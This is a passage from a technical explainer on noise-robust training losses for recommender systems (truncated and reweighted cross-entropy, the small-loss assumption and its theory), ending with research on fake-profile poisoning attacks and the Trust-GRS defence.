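Zhang and Sabuncu wanted to combine the strengths of the two extremes. Ghosh and colleagues had shown that a loss tolerates label noise if it is symmetric, meaning that its values over all possible labels always add up to the same total. The straight line is symmetric because (1 − ŷ) + ŷ is always 1. With a symmetric loss, the best model on the noisy data is also the best model on the clean data, provided that errors are equally likely in every direction and not too frequent (under half of the labels when there are two classes). Cross-entropy has no such guarantee.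 At β = 0.2 the total for two classes varies between 1.29 and 5, so there is only a loose bound on how much the noise can harm the model.

Even the full guarantee would not apply well to clicks, because the errors are mis-clicks among recorded interactions and unseen items among sampled negatives, and these need not be equally common. Zhang and Sabuncu's result for unequal error rates requires a model that fits the clean data perfectly, which no recommender does. The support for R-CE is therefore experimental.

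The straight line also makes training slow. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Zhang and Sabuncu trained a network on correct labels with each loss. Accuracy peaked at 38.29% within 2,000 passes through the data with mean absolute error, but reached 39.92% after seven passes with cross-entropy. Cross-entropy gives extra emphasis to examples that the model gets wrong, and the network learned very slowly without it. Values between 0 and 1 keep some of that emphasis.

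Zhang and Sabuncu also proposed a truncated version that combines the ideas behind T-CE and R-CE. Any example with a score below a threshold (0.5 in their experiments) has a constant loss and so no influence on training. They noticed that such a threshold would discard most examples at the start of training. T-CE's rising drop rate addresses the same problem.

### How hard a badly fitting interaction still pushes

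Under R-CE, an observed interaction pushes on its raw score with strength ŷ^β · (1 − ŷ), which is the ordinary push, 1 − ŷ, multiplied by the weight, ŷ^β. The table shows this strength for several values of β.

| Score ŷ | β = 0 (ordinary) | β = 0.2 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
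| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Under ordinary training, an interaction's push keeps growing as the fit gets worse. Under R-CE, the push peaks at a score of β/(1 + β), which is 0.17 for β = 0.2, and declines at lower scores. R-CE is therefore redescending, but the decline is very slow when β is small. At β = 0.2, the push from an interaction with a score of 0.01 is still four times that from one with a score of 0.9, compared with ten times under ordinary training. The two would be equal only if the lower score fell to about 0.000009.

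In the batch of ten worked through for T-CE, the interactions with scores of 0.2 and 0.05 account for 43% of the total push under ordinary training. R-CE at β = 0.2 reduces this to 35%, and T-CE at a drop rate of 20% reduces it to zero. R-CE therefore removes only a small part of the harm if the two are mis-clicks, but it still lets the model learn from them if they are a user's first gardening purchases.

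### Focal loss, the same idea in reverse

Wang and colleagues modelled their weight on focal loss, which Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, designed for finding objects in photographs. A detector of the kind they studied checks around 100,000 locations per image, and only a few contain an object. Each empty location is easy to classify and has a small loss, but together they swamp the rest. Focal loss shrinks the loss of easy examples:

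−(1 − p)^γ · log p

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label and γ is a setting, for which Lin and colleagues found 2 to work best. An example with p = 0.9 then has a hundredth of its ordinary loss, while one with p = 0.1 keeps 81% of it. R-CE uses p^β where focal loss uses (1 − p)^γ, so it favours the easy examples instead. Lin and colleagues themselves describe focal loss as playing the opposite role to a robust loss.

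Focal loss suits data with mostly correct labels, where the model can still learn from hard examples, while R-CE suits data where many examples are hard because their labels are wrong. Interaction data contains both kinds of hard examples.

Birrell and Ebrahimi (2025), in *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels*, compared such losses on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, after corrupting the training labels. The noise was either scattered, where a wrong label can be any other class, or structured, where it is always a particular similar class, so that trucks become automobiles and cats become dogs. Their method, ANTIDOTE, is closely related to R-CE. At each step it looks for the reweighting of the training examples that gives the lowest loss while staying within a set distance of equal weights. In the version they tested here, the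 resulting weight is proportional to e^(−L/λ), which is the R-CE weight with β = 1/λ, except that λ adjusts automatically during training. The table gives test accuracy at the end of training, averaged over three runs.

| Noise rate | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | Generalised cross-entropy | ANTIDOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 89.7% | 89.4% | 91.9% |
| 40%, scattered | 58.5% | 58.2% | 82.2% | 87.7% |
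| 20%, structured | 83.8% | 83.1% | 86.2% | 89.9% |
| 40%, structured | 75.3% | 74.7% | 74.0% | 84.6% |

With scattered noise, generalised cross-entropy recovered most of the lost accuracy, and focal loss did no better than cross-entropy. With structured noise, the advantage of generalised cross-entropy was small at a 20% noise rate and gone at 40%. A network can learn a consistent error, such as labelling trucks as automobiles, and the wrong labels then fit well and keep their weight. ANTIDOTE did much better on structured noise, so a weight that falls with loss can still work there if its steepness is adapted. Stray clicks resemble scattered noise, while thousands of clicks on one misleading headline are closer to structured noise.

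### Results on recommenders

Wang and colleagues tested R-CE in 2020 with the same models and datasets as T-CE. Averaged over the twelve measures for each model, R-CE improved on ordinary training by 5.13% for GMF, 14.36% for NeuMF and 2.46% for CDAE. The gains for T-CE were 8.10%, 12.98% and 5.36%. In the 36 comparisons between the two losses, T-CE did better in 26, R-CE did better in eight (six of them with NeuMF) and two were ties.

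They explained T-CE's lead by noting that noisy interactions keep some influence under R-CE and that T-CE has two settings to tune instead of one. The second explanation counts less in T-CE's favor than it seems to, because a method with more settings has more chances to get a good result by luck.

An extended version of the study, *Learning Robust Recommender from Noisy Implicit Feedback* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2021), revised several figures, including those for ordinary training. The table shows R-CE's average gain over ordinary training on each dataset in both versions.

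| Model | Version | Adressa | Amazon-book | Yelp | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMF | 2020 | +0.9% | +11.0% | +3.5% | +5.13% |
| GMF | extended | −0.3% | +10.5% | +2.8% | +4.34% |
| NeuMF | 2020 | +19.0% | +21.9% | +2.2% | +14.36% |
| NeuMF | extended | +0.3% | +20.4% | +5.7% | +8.77% |
| CDAE | both | +0.5% | +3.0% | +3.9% | +2.46% |

NeuMF's 19% gain on Adressa disappeared in the extended version because ordinary training did much better. Its Recall@3 rose from 0.1094 in the first version to 0.1416, the same figure reported for both T-CE and R-CE in the first version. The original baseline had probably been poorly trained. T-CE's large gain on Adressa also disappeared, and T-CE now scores below ordinary training on three of NeuMF's four measures there.

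With the revised figures, R-CE has almost no effect on Adressa, the dataset with by far the most noise. It raised NeuMF's Recall@20 from 0.3159 to 0.3185, while removing all the noise gave 0.4040, so R-CE closed about 3% of the gap. With 59% of the clicks labelled noisy, the model may learn the noisy pattern as readily as the genuine one, in which case loss does little to distinguish noisy clicks from genuine ones.

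Most of the gain comes from Amazon-book, where only 7% of the interactions are noisy. R-CE improved NeuMF by about 20% on that dataset, roughly twice as much as removing all the noise did, though the two results use recommendation lists of different lengths. T-CE also improved it more than removing the noise did. Since R-CE discards no data, the extra improvement can't come only from dropping data. Both losses limit how closely the model fits its hardest interactions, genuine or not, which may itself prevent overfitting on a catalogue of 98,663 books with few purchases each.

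Wang and colleagues acknowledge that hard interactions may be more informative than easy ones, and describe the choice of β as a trade-off between denoising and learning. They argue that in noisy data, hard interactions are more likely to harm a model than help it. When they grouped users by activity, both losses improved GMF in all four groups, including the least active, which gives this argument some support.

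R-CE is easier to tune than T-CE. Wang and colleagues tried values of β from 0.05 to 1, and GMF did best between 0.15 and 0.3 on both Amazon-book and Yelp. Even in that range, a badly fitting interaction with a score of 0.01 has 2.6 to 5 times as much influence on training as a well-fitting one with a score of 0.9. Zhang and Sabuncu used a much higher value, 0.7, in one of their demonstrations on images. Recommenders may need a lower value because their data is so sparse that many genuine interactions also fit badly for a long time.

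### R-CE delays the fitting of noise

Wang and colleagues also tracked the losses of the noisy interactions while training GMF on Amazon-book. Under ordinary training these losses started high but fell to about the same level as the rest, which means the model had memorised the noise. Under T-CE they rose. Under R-CE they fell throughout training but stayed above the losses of the other interactions, so R-CE slowed the memorising but didn't prevent it.

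The size of the gradient explains the difference. Suppose a mis-click has a score of 0.05 and nothing else affects that score. In plain gradient descent with small steps, R-CE at β = 0.2 needs about 40% more steps than ordinary training to raise the score to 0.5. R-CE therefore delays fitting the mis-click but doesn't prevent it if training runs long enough. How much R-CE helps depends on when training stops, which researchers usually decide using validation data that contains the same kind of noise.

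R-CE delays the learning of doubtful interactions, which is an advantage over truncation when those interactions are genuine. A purchase that T-CE drops early tends to stay dropped, while under R-CE its score keeps rising and the model eventually learns it. The model also learns mis-clicks that had similar losses.

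## Why a large loss is taken as a warning sign

Truncated and reweighted losses judge each interaction by a single number, so they need a reason to treat a badly fitting interaction as a doubtful one. The usual argument goes like this:

1. A flexible model learns regular patterns before it memorises exceptions.
2. Unreliable interactions are exceptions.
3. Unreliable interactions therefore have larger losses early in training.
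4. Ranking interactions by loss therefore ranks them by reliability.

The last step in the argument is the small-loss assumption, that the probability that an observed interaction is genuine falls as its loss rises. Zeng and colleagues stated it formally in 2026 and describe it as a modelling heuristic, which may or may not hold for a given set of clicks. The support is strong for the first steps of the argument and weaker for the later ones.

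### Patterns before exceptions

Most of the evidence that models learn patterns before they memorize individual examples comes from images. A large neural network can fit completely random labels, so Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) asked in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* whether it also fits real data by memorizing it. They trained networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, in some runs replacing the labels with random ones or the images with random pixels.

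In one test, a network was trained on images of digits for a single pass, and this was repeated 100 times from different random starting points. With real digits, the network got many images right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. With random pixels, the images differed in difficulty no more than would be expected by chance. This is because real images share patterns that a network learns quickly, which random pixels lack.

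In another test they randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then fell as it fitted the random labels. They also found that dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, slowed memorisation of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real ones.

*Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, explains why models fit clean examples before wrongly labelled ones by how gradients add up. Examples that share a pattern push the parameters in the same direction, while wrongly labelled examples push in conflicting directions and largely cancel out. The same should happen in a recommender. Suppose a reader has clicked on forty cycling articles and, by mistake, on one celebrity story. The forty clicks push the reader's vector in roughly the same direction and outweigh the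 one. Under cross-entropy, each click pushes with strength 1 − ŷ, where ŷ is the click's predicted probability, so the cycling clicks push less once the model fits them well. The mistaken click still pushes at nearly full strength, and the model starts to fit it too.

*On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) summarises earlier mathematical work on simple networks that have only linear layers and are trained with squared error. These networks learn the largest singular values of the data first and memorise noise late. A singular value measures how strongly one pattern runs through a matrix. Matrix factorisation is a two-layer network of this kind, so the result is a fair guide to what a recommender learns first.

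If 1,000 users all read the same 100 articles and nothing else, that block of the click matrix has a singular value of √(1,000 × 100), or about 316. A single click by a user with no other history, on an article with no other readers, has a singular value of 1. A misleading article clicked by 1,000 people who have nothing else in common has a singular value of √1,000, or about 32, so the result implies that the model should learn it well before the single click.

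Arpit and colleagues deliberately used random noise, which contained no pattern to learn. This noise resembles stray clicks more than clicks on a misleading headline.

### The loss gap in recommenders

Wang and colleagues based their two losses on a plot of the average loss of genuine and noisy clicks, tracked separately while they trained NeuMF on Adressa in the ordinary way. The noisy clicks had clearly larger losses over the first 1,000 training steps, or between one and a half and three passes through the data. By the end of training, the two averages had settled at about the same level, as they also did for GMF on Amazon-book.

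Larger losses for noisy clicks are surprising on Adressa, where 59% of clicks count as noisy. Since noisy clicks aren't rare there, they must be exceptions in being less regular, so that a short click is less useful for predicting another short click than a long read is for predicting another long read.

*From Entity Reliability to Clean Feedback* found the same gap in 2025. Under ordinary training, noisy interactions generally had a higher average loss than genuine ones, and later both averages fell towards zero. The study also sorted the users and items of the Yelp dataset by how much of their data was noisy. After one pass of training GMF, the average loss of a group tended to rise with its noise share. (The study uses this to weight whole users and items as well as single interactions.)

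The two studies probably used the same noise labels on the same data, which makes them less independent than they look. Both report exactly 260,581 noisy interactions on Yelp and 199,475 on Amazon-book, even though the 2025 paper says it counts ratings of 3 or lower as noise and Wang and colleagues counted ratings below 3.

The 2025 paper also found that the share of noisy interactions ranged from 0% to 100% across individual users and items. Some of this spread comes from small samples, since an item with three reviews can easily have three noisy ones. But the paper also attributes it to clickbait items and to users who click without much purpose. If that is right, much of the noise is concentrated in particular users and items rather than scattered, and a model can learn it as a pattern.

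These findings support the claim that unreliable interactions have larger losses on average early in training. A filter has to sort individual interactions, which is harder.

### What the loss of a click measures

The loss of an observed interaction depends only on the model's score, which comes from the user's other interactions and from other people's interactions with the item. A small loss therefore means that the click was predictable, whether or not the user was glad to have clicked.

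It is possible to work out roughly what score a well-trained model gives. Take a group of readers with the same tastes, so that the model gives all of them the same score for a certain article, and let c be the share of the group that clicks on it. Every click enters training as a positive. A reader who did not click contributes a negative for this article only if the random sampling happens to pick it, with probability s. Cross-entropy is then lowest when the score equals the positives divided by the total:

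ŷ = c / ( c + (1 − c) · s )

On a site with 10,000 articles, for readers with 100 clicks each and one sampled negative per click, s is about 1%. The formula then gives these values:

| Share of the group that clicks | Score ŷ | Loss | R-CE weight at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.98 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 2.4 | 0.62 |

Suppose the article in the top row has a misleading headline. One reader in ten clicks on it, and nine out of ten of those close it within seconds. The article in the bottom row is a long report on the local school budget. One reader in a thousand opens it, and nearly all of them read it to the end. T-CE keeps the clicks on the headline and drops the clicks on the school budget. R-CE keeps both but gives the headline clicks more than one and a half times the weight of the school budget clicks. Both losses favor the wrong clicks, and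 more training data would only make the model's scores more certain.

A real model shares information between articles and never fits a group this exactly, so the numbers are only a rough guide. But the score rises with c for any value of s, so the direction of the effect doesn't depend on these details.

Wang and colleagues expected noisy interactions to have large losses. They argued that a noisy interaction is with an item the user dislikes, so the item probably resembles those the user never touched, which the model learns to score low. This reasoning works for a stray click on a news article, because few similar readers clicked on the same article. It fails when a reader clicks because of an appealing headline and then dislikes the article. Many similar readers clicked on it too, so the model predicts the click and the loss is small. Genuine interactions can also have large losses, mainly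 when they involve tail items, which have few other interactions to predict them from.

### Why the log can't settle it

No cleverer method could tell the headline from a good article using clicks alone, because liking and misled clicks can add up to the same click rate. A little algebra shows how much room this leaves. Let π be the share of the group that would like the article, a the chance that a person who would like it clicks, and b the chance that a person who would not like it clicks anyway. Then

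c = π · a + (1 − π) · b

reliability = π · a / c

The log gives c, but π, a and b are unknown and only one equation relates them to c. Any reliability between 0 and 1 therefore fits any click rate. Setting π to r and both a and b to c gives a reliability of r. This describes people who click without regard to whether they will like the article, and the clicks are the same for r = 0.1 and r = 0.9.

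Something from outside the clicks would settle it, such as reading times or ratings for some of the interactions. Otherwise the method has to assume something about a and b. The simplest assumption is that both are the same for every article, with a larger than b. The equations then give

reliability = a / (a − b) · (1 − b / c)

and this rises with c. If people click on 20% of what they would like and on 0.05% of what they would not, an article with a click rate of 10% has a reliability of 99.7%, and one with a click rate of 0.1% has a reliability of 50%. Under this assumption the ranking by loss is right after all. A popular article is popular because people like it, and accidental clicks make up a larger share of the few clicks that an obscure one gets.

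The small-loss assumption is close to assuming that every item attracts unwanted clicks at the same rate. A misleading headline violates this because it attracts them at a far higher rate than other items.

### A theorem about ranking by loss

The main theoretical result on the small-loss criterion depends on the same condition. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (Gui, Wang and Tian, 2021) studies classifiers trained on partly wrong labels. It assumes class-conditional noise, meaning that the chance of a wrong label depends only on an example's true class. A table T then describes the noise completely, where T(i,j) is the probability that an example of class i carries the label j.

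Gui and colleagues proved that the network with the lowest expected cross-entropy on the noisy data reproduces the table T of label-noise probabilities. For an example of true class i, it gives label j the probability T(i,j). Among the examples labelled "cat", the real cats have a loss of −log T(cat, cat) and the mislabelled dogs have a loss of −log T(dog, cat), so the real cats have the smaller loss if T(cat, cat) is larger than T(dog, cat). Gui and colleagues require the table to be diagonally dominant, meaning that each T(i,i) is larger than every other entry in its row and its column.

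Suppose that each class has 40% of its labels switched to the next class in a fixed order. Correct examples then have a loss of −log 0.6 ≈ 0.51, and wrong ones have a loss of −log 0.4 ≈ 0.92. If the rate rises to 60%, the two values swap, and selecting examples with small losses keeps mostly wrong ones. Gui and colleagues found that wrongly labelled CIFAR-10 images could have smaller losses than correctly labelled ones once the noise rate reached 50% or 60%.

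Real networks never reach the ideal, so a second theorem allows for some error. The ranking still holds if the network's probabilities are off by less than half the difference between the two entries. That limit is 0.1 in the 40% example. Networks trained on more data came closer to the ideal and separated correct from wrong examples better.

In a recommender, the true classes are "likes" and "dislikes", and the label is whether the log has an interaction. The full condition is unrealistic there because it would require people to have interacted with more than half of everything they would like. But the step of the proof that ranks examples with the same label needs only the column condition. For observed interactions, this means that people are more likely to interact with an item they like than with one they don't (a > b), which few would dispute on average.

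The condition that is harder to meet is class-conditional noise, which requires the same noise rates a and b for every user and item. Gui and colleagues leave noise that varies between examples to future work. They found that losses were not comparable between classes, particularly when similar classes were mixed up, and they recommend ranking examples within each class. With 40% of the labels in the affected classes wrong in this way, ranking within classes raised the share of correct labels among the selected images from 92% to 95%. T-CE ranks all the positives in a batch together, regardless of item.

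### How self-paced learning leads to a threshold

A theorem about ranking applies to a finished model, but T-CE uses the ranking during training, when its choices affect what the model learns next. Self-paced learning has the same structure and a longer history of theory. *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models* (Kumar, Packer and Koller, 2010) starts with examples that are easy for the current model and adds harder ones later, to keep training from getting stuck in bad solutions.

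In the general form that Meng, Zhao and Jiang (2015), in *What Objective Does Self-paced Learning Indeed Optimize?*, analysed, every example i has a weight vᵢ between 0 and 1, and training chooses the weights and the model together. The simplest version minimises

Σ ( vᵢ · Lᵢ − λ · vᵢ )

where Lᵢ is the loss of example i and λ is a setting. The second term is a reward for using examples, and without it the best choice would be to give every example a weight of 0. If the model stays fixed for a moment, each example contributes vᵢ · (Lᵢ − λ). This is a straight line in vᵢ, so its lowest point is always at one of the ends. If the loss is below λ, the best weight is 1. If it is above λ, the best weight is 0. Nobody has to put the hard threshold in by hand, and it is the same rule that T-CE applies to positives, with λ in place of τ.

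Training then alternates between choosing the weights and updating the model. Meng and colleagues showed that this procedure amounts to minimising

Σ min( Lᵢ, λ )

which is the ordinary loss with a cap. An example with a loss of 3 and one with a loss of 30 cost the same if λ is 1.6, and neither affects the model, because the capped loss is flat there. This accounts for the robustness to extreme outliers.

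A smoother reward gives smoother weights, and integrating those weights from a loss of zero to a loss of L gives the corresponding capped loss. The R-CE weight for a positive is e^(−βL). Its integral is (1 − e^(−βL)) / β, which equals (1 − ŷ^β) / β, the generalised cross-entropy loss that R-CE minimises. T-CE and R-CE therefore both cap the loss, T-CE with a hard cutoff and R-CE with smoothly decreasing weights.

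Meng and colleagues proved that the total capped loss never rises from one round to the next. *On Convergence Property of Implicit Self-paced Objective* (2017) proved that, under fairly weak conditions, the procedure also converges to critical points, where small changes to the model no longer lower the objective. A capped loss can have many such points, and the starting model influences which one training reaches.

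This mathematics shows that dropping large losses is consistent, but it doesn't show that the interactions behind them are unreliable. The result would hold even if every large loss came from a genuine interaction. Self-paced learning also runs in the opposite direction to T-CE, since its threshold rises until the model trains on all the data, while T-CE starts with all the data and drops more as training proceeds.

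*Step-E* (Du, 2025) compares the two directions on CIFAR-100N, a version of CIFAR-100 with real human labeling mistakes. Ordinary training reached 43.3% accuracy, and self-paced learning 43.7%. Its own method trains on everything for ten passes and then drops a growing share of the images with the largest losses, up to 45% of them. It reached 50.4%, against 60.5% for training on the correct labels. Du set the maximum share a little above the true noise rate, which a platform would not know. Capping losses at a fixed level, chosen early in training, gave 9.9%. In the theoretical argument, Du assumes that some threshold separates all clean examples from all corrupted ones, and notes that systematic noise that is easy to learn could get past the filter.

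### When trimming finds the right model

*Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (Shen and Sanghavi, 2018) proves a theorem about recovering the true rule behind the data. Like software for least trimmed squares, its method alternates between fitting a model and dropping examples, keeping the share α with the smallest losses in each round. The theorem covers models that predict a number from a fixed set of features, where the number follows a true linear rule plus a small random error in clean examples and can be anything in bad ones.

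The guarantee requires clean examples to make up more than a certain share of the data, and α to be smaller than that share. The features must also be well spread out, and there must be somewhat more examples than features. Then, with high probability, each round at least halves the distance between the model and the true rule, apart from a remainder that depends on the size of the random errors. More data doesn't eliminate this remainder, so the model ends up close to the true rule but doesn't reach it.

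Two of these conditions fit recommenders badly. The theorem requires dropping a larger share of the data than is noisy, which on Adressa would be over 59% of the clicks. On the other two datasets, T-CE already lost accuracy sharply when it dropped more than 40%. The theorem also requires correct features and allows errors only in the numbers to predict. In collaborative filtering, the features are the user and item vectors, which the model learns from the same clicks, including the misleading ones.

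Shen and Sanghavi also studied data in which different groups of examples follow different consistent rules. The method converges to one of these rules if that rule's share of the data is larger than α and the starting model is close enough to it, whether or not people would call that rule correct. As with least trimmed squares, a bad first fit can therefore lead the method to keep the wrong examples. In recommendation, this is a concern mainly for coordinated fake profiles, which follow a consistent rule of their own.

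Systematic errors don't defeat the method by themselves, though. On CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong, Shen and Sanghavi compared random errors with errors that always turn one class into the same other class:

| Errors (30% of labels) | Ordinary training | Iterative trimming | Clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.6% | 88.2% | 90.7% |
| Systematic | 73.5% | 87.1% | 90.7% |

Trimming recovered most of the lost accuracy in both cases. This agrees with the diagonal condition of Gui and colleagues, because at 30% the correct label was still the most common one for every class. Trimming also worked against a planted attack in which 5% of the images in one class came from another class and carried a small watermark. With ordinary training, the network assigned 96% to 98% of new watermarked images to the attacker's class, compared with 0.1% to 1.3% after trimming. Shen and Sanghavi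 got this result by stopping the early rounds of training before the network memorised the planted images. Without early stopping, the defence performed poorly.

### From a gap in averages to a ranking

Even where noisy examples have larger losses on average, their losses can overlap so much with those of clean examples that a single example's loss is weak evidence of whether that example is noisy. Li and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Small-Loss*, measured this overlap for medical image classifiers, working mainly with 25,331 photographs of skin lesions in eight diagnostic categories. They used a large, frozen pretrained network to convert each photograph into a list of numbers, and trained a small classifier to predict the diagnosis from those numbers. They changed some of the labels, either to a random category or to a similar-looking one, and compared the losses of the correct and wrong labels.

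| Wrong labels | Mean loss, correct labels | Mean loss, wrong labels | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, random | 1.36 | 2.23 | 53% |
| 40%, random | 1.58 | 2.12 | 61% |
| 40%, similar category | 1.23 | 1.62 | 61% |

The overlap is the area that the two loss distributions share, from 0% when they are completely separate to 100% when they are identical. Li and Wang interpret an overlap of 61% as the share of images that loss can't sort. This is a little too strong, because a loss inside the shared area can still be more typical of one group than of the other. On an equal mix of correct and wrong labels, the best possible rule based on loss has an error rate of half the overlap. It would be right about 70% of the time at 61% overlap and 73% of the time at 53%, compared with 50% for guessing.

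Loss was much more useful for picking out clean images than for picking out mislabeled ones. With 40% random errors, 95% of the images in the lowest 39% by loss were correctly labeled. With errors between similar categories, the figure was 82%. When Li and Wang kept about 60% of the images in that second case, only 68% of those were correctly labeled. About 53% of the images they left out were therefore mislabeled, compared with 40% in the whole set, so the filter was only 1.3 times as good as chance at finding wrong labels. T-CE also uses high loss to pick out bad examples.

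The percentages don't carry over to recommenders. Li and Wang attribute the overlap partly to the frozen network, which limits how well the small classifier can tell examples apart, and they cite overlaps of 20% to 30% for image models whose main network is partly trainable. Recommenders train all of their vectors, which should reduce the overlap. But a model such as GMF has only the identities of the user and the item, whereas an image contains evidence about its label that doesn't depend on anyone's labelling. The noise in the image study was also artificial.

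The skin photographs can be roughly compared with T-CE's results on Amazon-book, where T-CE dropped about half of the noisy purchases and between 23% and 36% of the genuine ones, depending on which published figures one trusts. Those two shares differ by 14 to 27 percentage points, while the best cut-off for the skin photographs would give a difference of 39 to 47 points. T-CE's cut-off may not have been the best one, but the comparison gives no sign that loss separates noisy from genuine purchases better than it separates the photographs. If anything, it separates the purchases less well, even though T-CE itself raises the losses of the purchases it drops.

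## Fake profiles that the model fits easily

Noisy clicks and purchases had larger losses than genuine ones on average, at least early in training, but this may not hold for poisoned interactions. An attacker chooses every interaction in a fake profile, and profiles that support one another promote a product better than random ones do. In a 2025 study of nine attacks, which provides the most detailed measurements so far, the model fitted the fake profiles sooner than it fitted real users.

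### Nine attacks and a deletion test

In *Trust-GRS*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained LightGCN on data from the Chinese review site Douban after adding fake profiles from nine published attacks. Six of the attacks generate profiles with a neural network, and the other three use gradients to find the fake interactions that would promote the target items most. They ran each experiment ten times and compared the average loss of the fake data with that of the real data.

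In all nine attacks, the loss on the fake data fell faster early in training than the loss on the real data. The more fake data there was, the faster its loss fell. The loss also fell faster for simpler attacks than for stronger ones, whose profiles resemble those of real users more closely.

Mu and colleagues then tried using small loss as a filter. They trained LightGCN for five passes on data poisoned by GOAT, one of the neural attacks, deleted the data with the smallest losses, and trained a fresh model on the rest. The last column of the table is the product of the first two.

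| Data deleted, smallest losses first | Fake share of the deleted data | Deleted fakes as a share of all data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 98% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 81% | 4.1% |
| 10% | 65% | 6.5% |

The bottom row is hard to reconcile with the study's standard injection rate of 5%, because fake accounts with histories of average length could not supply 6.5% of the data. The fake accounts may have had longer histories than the real ones, but the study does not explain the figure. Still, the fakes were clearly concentrated at the small-loss end of the ranking, and T-CE discards from the large-loss end. On Yelp, T-CE reaches its full drop rate after 11 or 23 passes through the data. If losses there behaved like those in the Douban experiment, the model would have fitted most fake profiles well before then, and nearly everything T-CE dropped would be genuine.

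Deleting the best-fitting data did not stop the attack either. Some fake data had larger losses and was not deleted, and a model that trains for long enough can learn the targets from what remains. Accuracy also fell by up to 41% as the deleted share rose to 30%. The genuine interactions with the smallest losses show the common patterns most clearly, which is probably why deleting them reduced accuracy so much.

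Security researchers had already treated small loss as suspicious in image classifiers. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants training images that carry a small mark, so that the network later assigns any marked image to a class the attacker chose. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) looked for examples that the network learned unusually fast. According to *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), their method identifies the attack early in training and reverses its effect by gradient ascent, which changes the parameters to raise the loss on the suspect examples.

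With early stopping, Shen and Sanghavi's trimming defeated a planted watermark by dropping images with large losses, whereas the other defence singles out images with small losses. Which one works probably depends on how quickly the network learns the watermark.

### Why coordinated profiles fit well

Mu and colleagues suggest that the loss falls fast because the fake users are few and their profiles have a similar structure. Similarity matters because, under the rough formula given earlier, a well-trained model's score for an item rises with the share of a like-minded group that clicks on it. All the fake accounts click on the target, so if the model treats them as a group, that share is 100%, the score is 1 and the loss is 0.

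An obscure target also helps the attacker. If a film has three real ratings and 300 fake accounts rate it, about 99% of its ratings are fake, and the model has very little real data that could conflict with them.

The singular values from the previous section indicate how quickly the model learns each pattern. A block of 300 accounts that all interact with the same five targets has a singular value of √(300 × 5), or about 39. A misleading article clicked by 1,000 people with nothing else in common has one of about 32. In the simplified theory, the model therefore learns the attack at least as soon as it learns a popular piece of clickbait. Any filler items that the fake accounts share make the block larger.

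LightGCN's averaging over neighbours adds to this. The averaging alone gives similar vectors to accounts that share items, and it spreads the target's influence to users several links away. This is partly why Mu and colleagues designed their defence for graph models.

Some detectors that don't use loss rely on the same features. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) first flags accounts that are unusually similar to another account or that interact with an unusually large share of unpopular items. A language model then reads the item descriptions in each flagged history and classifies the account as real or fake. On MovieLens 1M, the first stage caught nearly all the fake accounts on average across six attacks. Similarity is not a foolproof signal, though. An older PCA-based detector found none of the fake accounts in four of the six attacks on the same data, while wrongly flagging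 about 17% of real users.

### From a few suspects to the target items

Small loss identified a few fake accounts with near certainty but could not find all of them without removing many real users. Trust-GRS therefore uses the first few to find the target items, and the target items to find the remaining fake accounts. Its item-ranking step, Shilling-Rank, works like this:

1. Train for five passes and take the 0.5% of the data with the smallest losses. Almost all of it should be fake.
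2. Build a graph that joins the users in this small set to their items.
3. Rank the items with a version of PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages. Items linked to more of the suspect users get higher ranks.
4. Rescale the ranks to run from 0 to 1 and read them as the probability that an item is a target. Items outside the small set get 0.
5. Give every user in the full dataset the average probability of the items in their history.

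Suppose the small set contains 20 fake accounts, each with the same five targets and 30 fillers drawn at random from 10,000 items. Each target has 20 links and most fillers have one, so the targets score 1 and most fillers score 0. A fake account outside the small set then scores about 5/35, or 0.14, and a real user with none of the targets scores close to 0. The gap between user scores is much smaller than the gap between item scores because the many fillers lower a fake account's score.

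Training then restarts with these probabilities. When LightGCN averages over neighbours, it gives less weight to those with a higher probability of being fake. Some models also use contrastive learning, which trains a model to tell users apart by comparing slightly altered versions of their data. For these models, Trust-GRS pushes suspected fakes away from real data.

Mu and colleagues tested the full Trust-GRS method against twelve attacks on three datasets, each time promoting five unpopular items. Without a defence, attack success on LightGCN ranged from 0.04% to 1.30%. It was far higher on four models with contrastive learning, at between 1.8% and 9.5% for the two strongest attacks. Trust-GRS reduced it to zero in every case. Of the five other defences, three barely changed the results and two helped only in some cases.

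Blocking the five target items is enough to produce zeros in every case, because the items were obscure and had no exposure before the attack. Avoiding blocking innocent items is harder, and for this the method depends on a threshold, above which items count as certainly fake and below which they count as genuine. Without the threshold, three of the stronger attacks on MovieLens 1M kept between half and nearly nine-tenths of their success. With lower thresholds the attacks failed, but recommendation accuracy also fell, by up to 31% under the CLeaR attack.

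The twelve attacks did not include a bandwagon attack. In a bandwagon profile, the popular filler items can have as many links as the targets, so Shilling-Rank could mistake these items for targets.

### How dropping large losses changes the fake share

Because T-CE drops the worst-fitting positives, it can leave the training data more poisoned than before. Let φ be the share of observed interactions that are fake, ε the drop rate, and q the share of the fake interactions that the filter drops. Among the interactions that remain, the fake share is

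φ · (1 − q) / (1 − ε)

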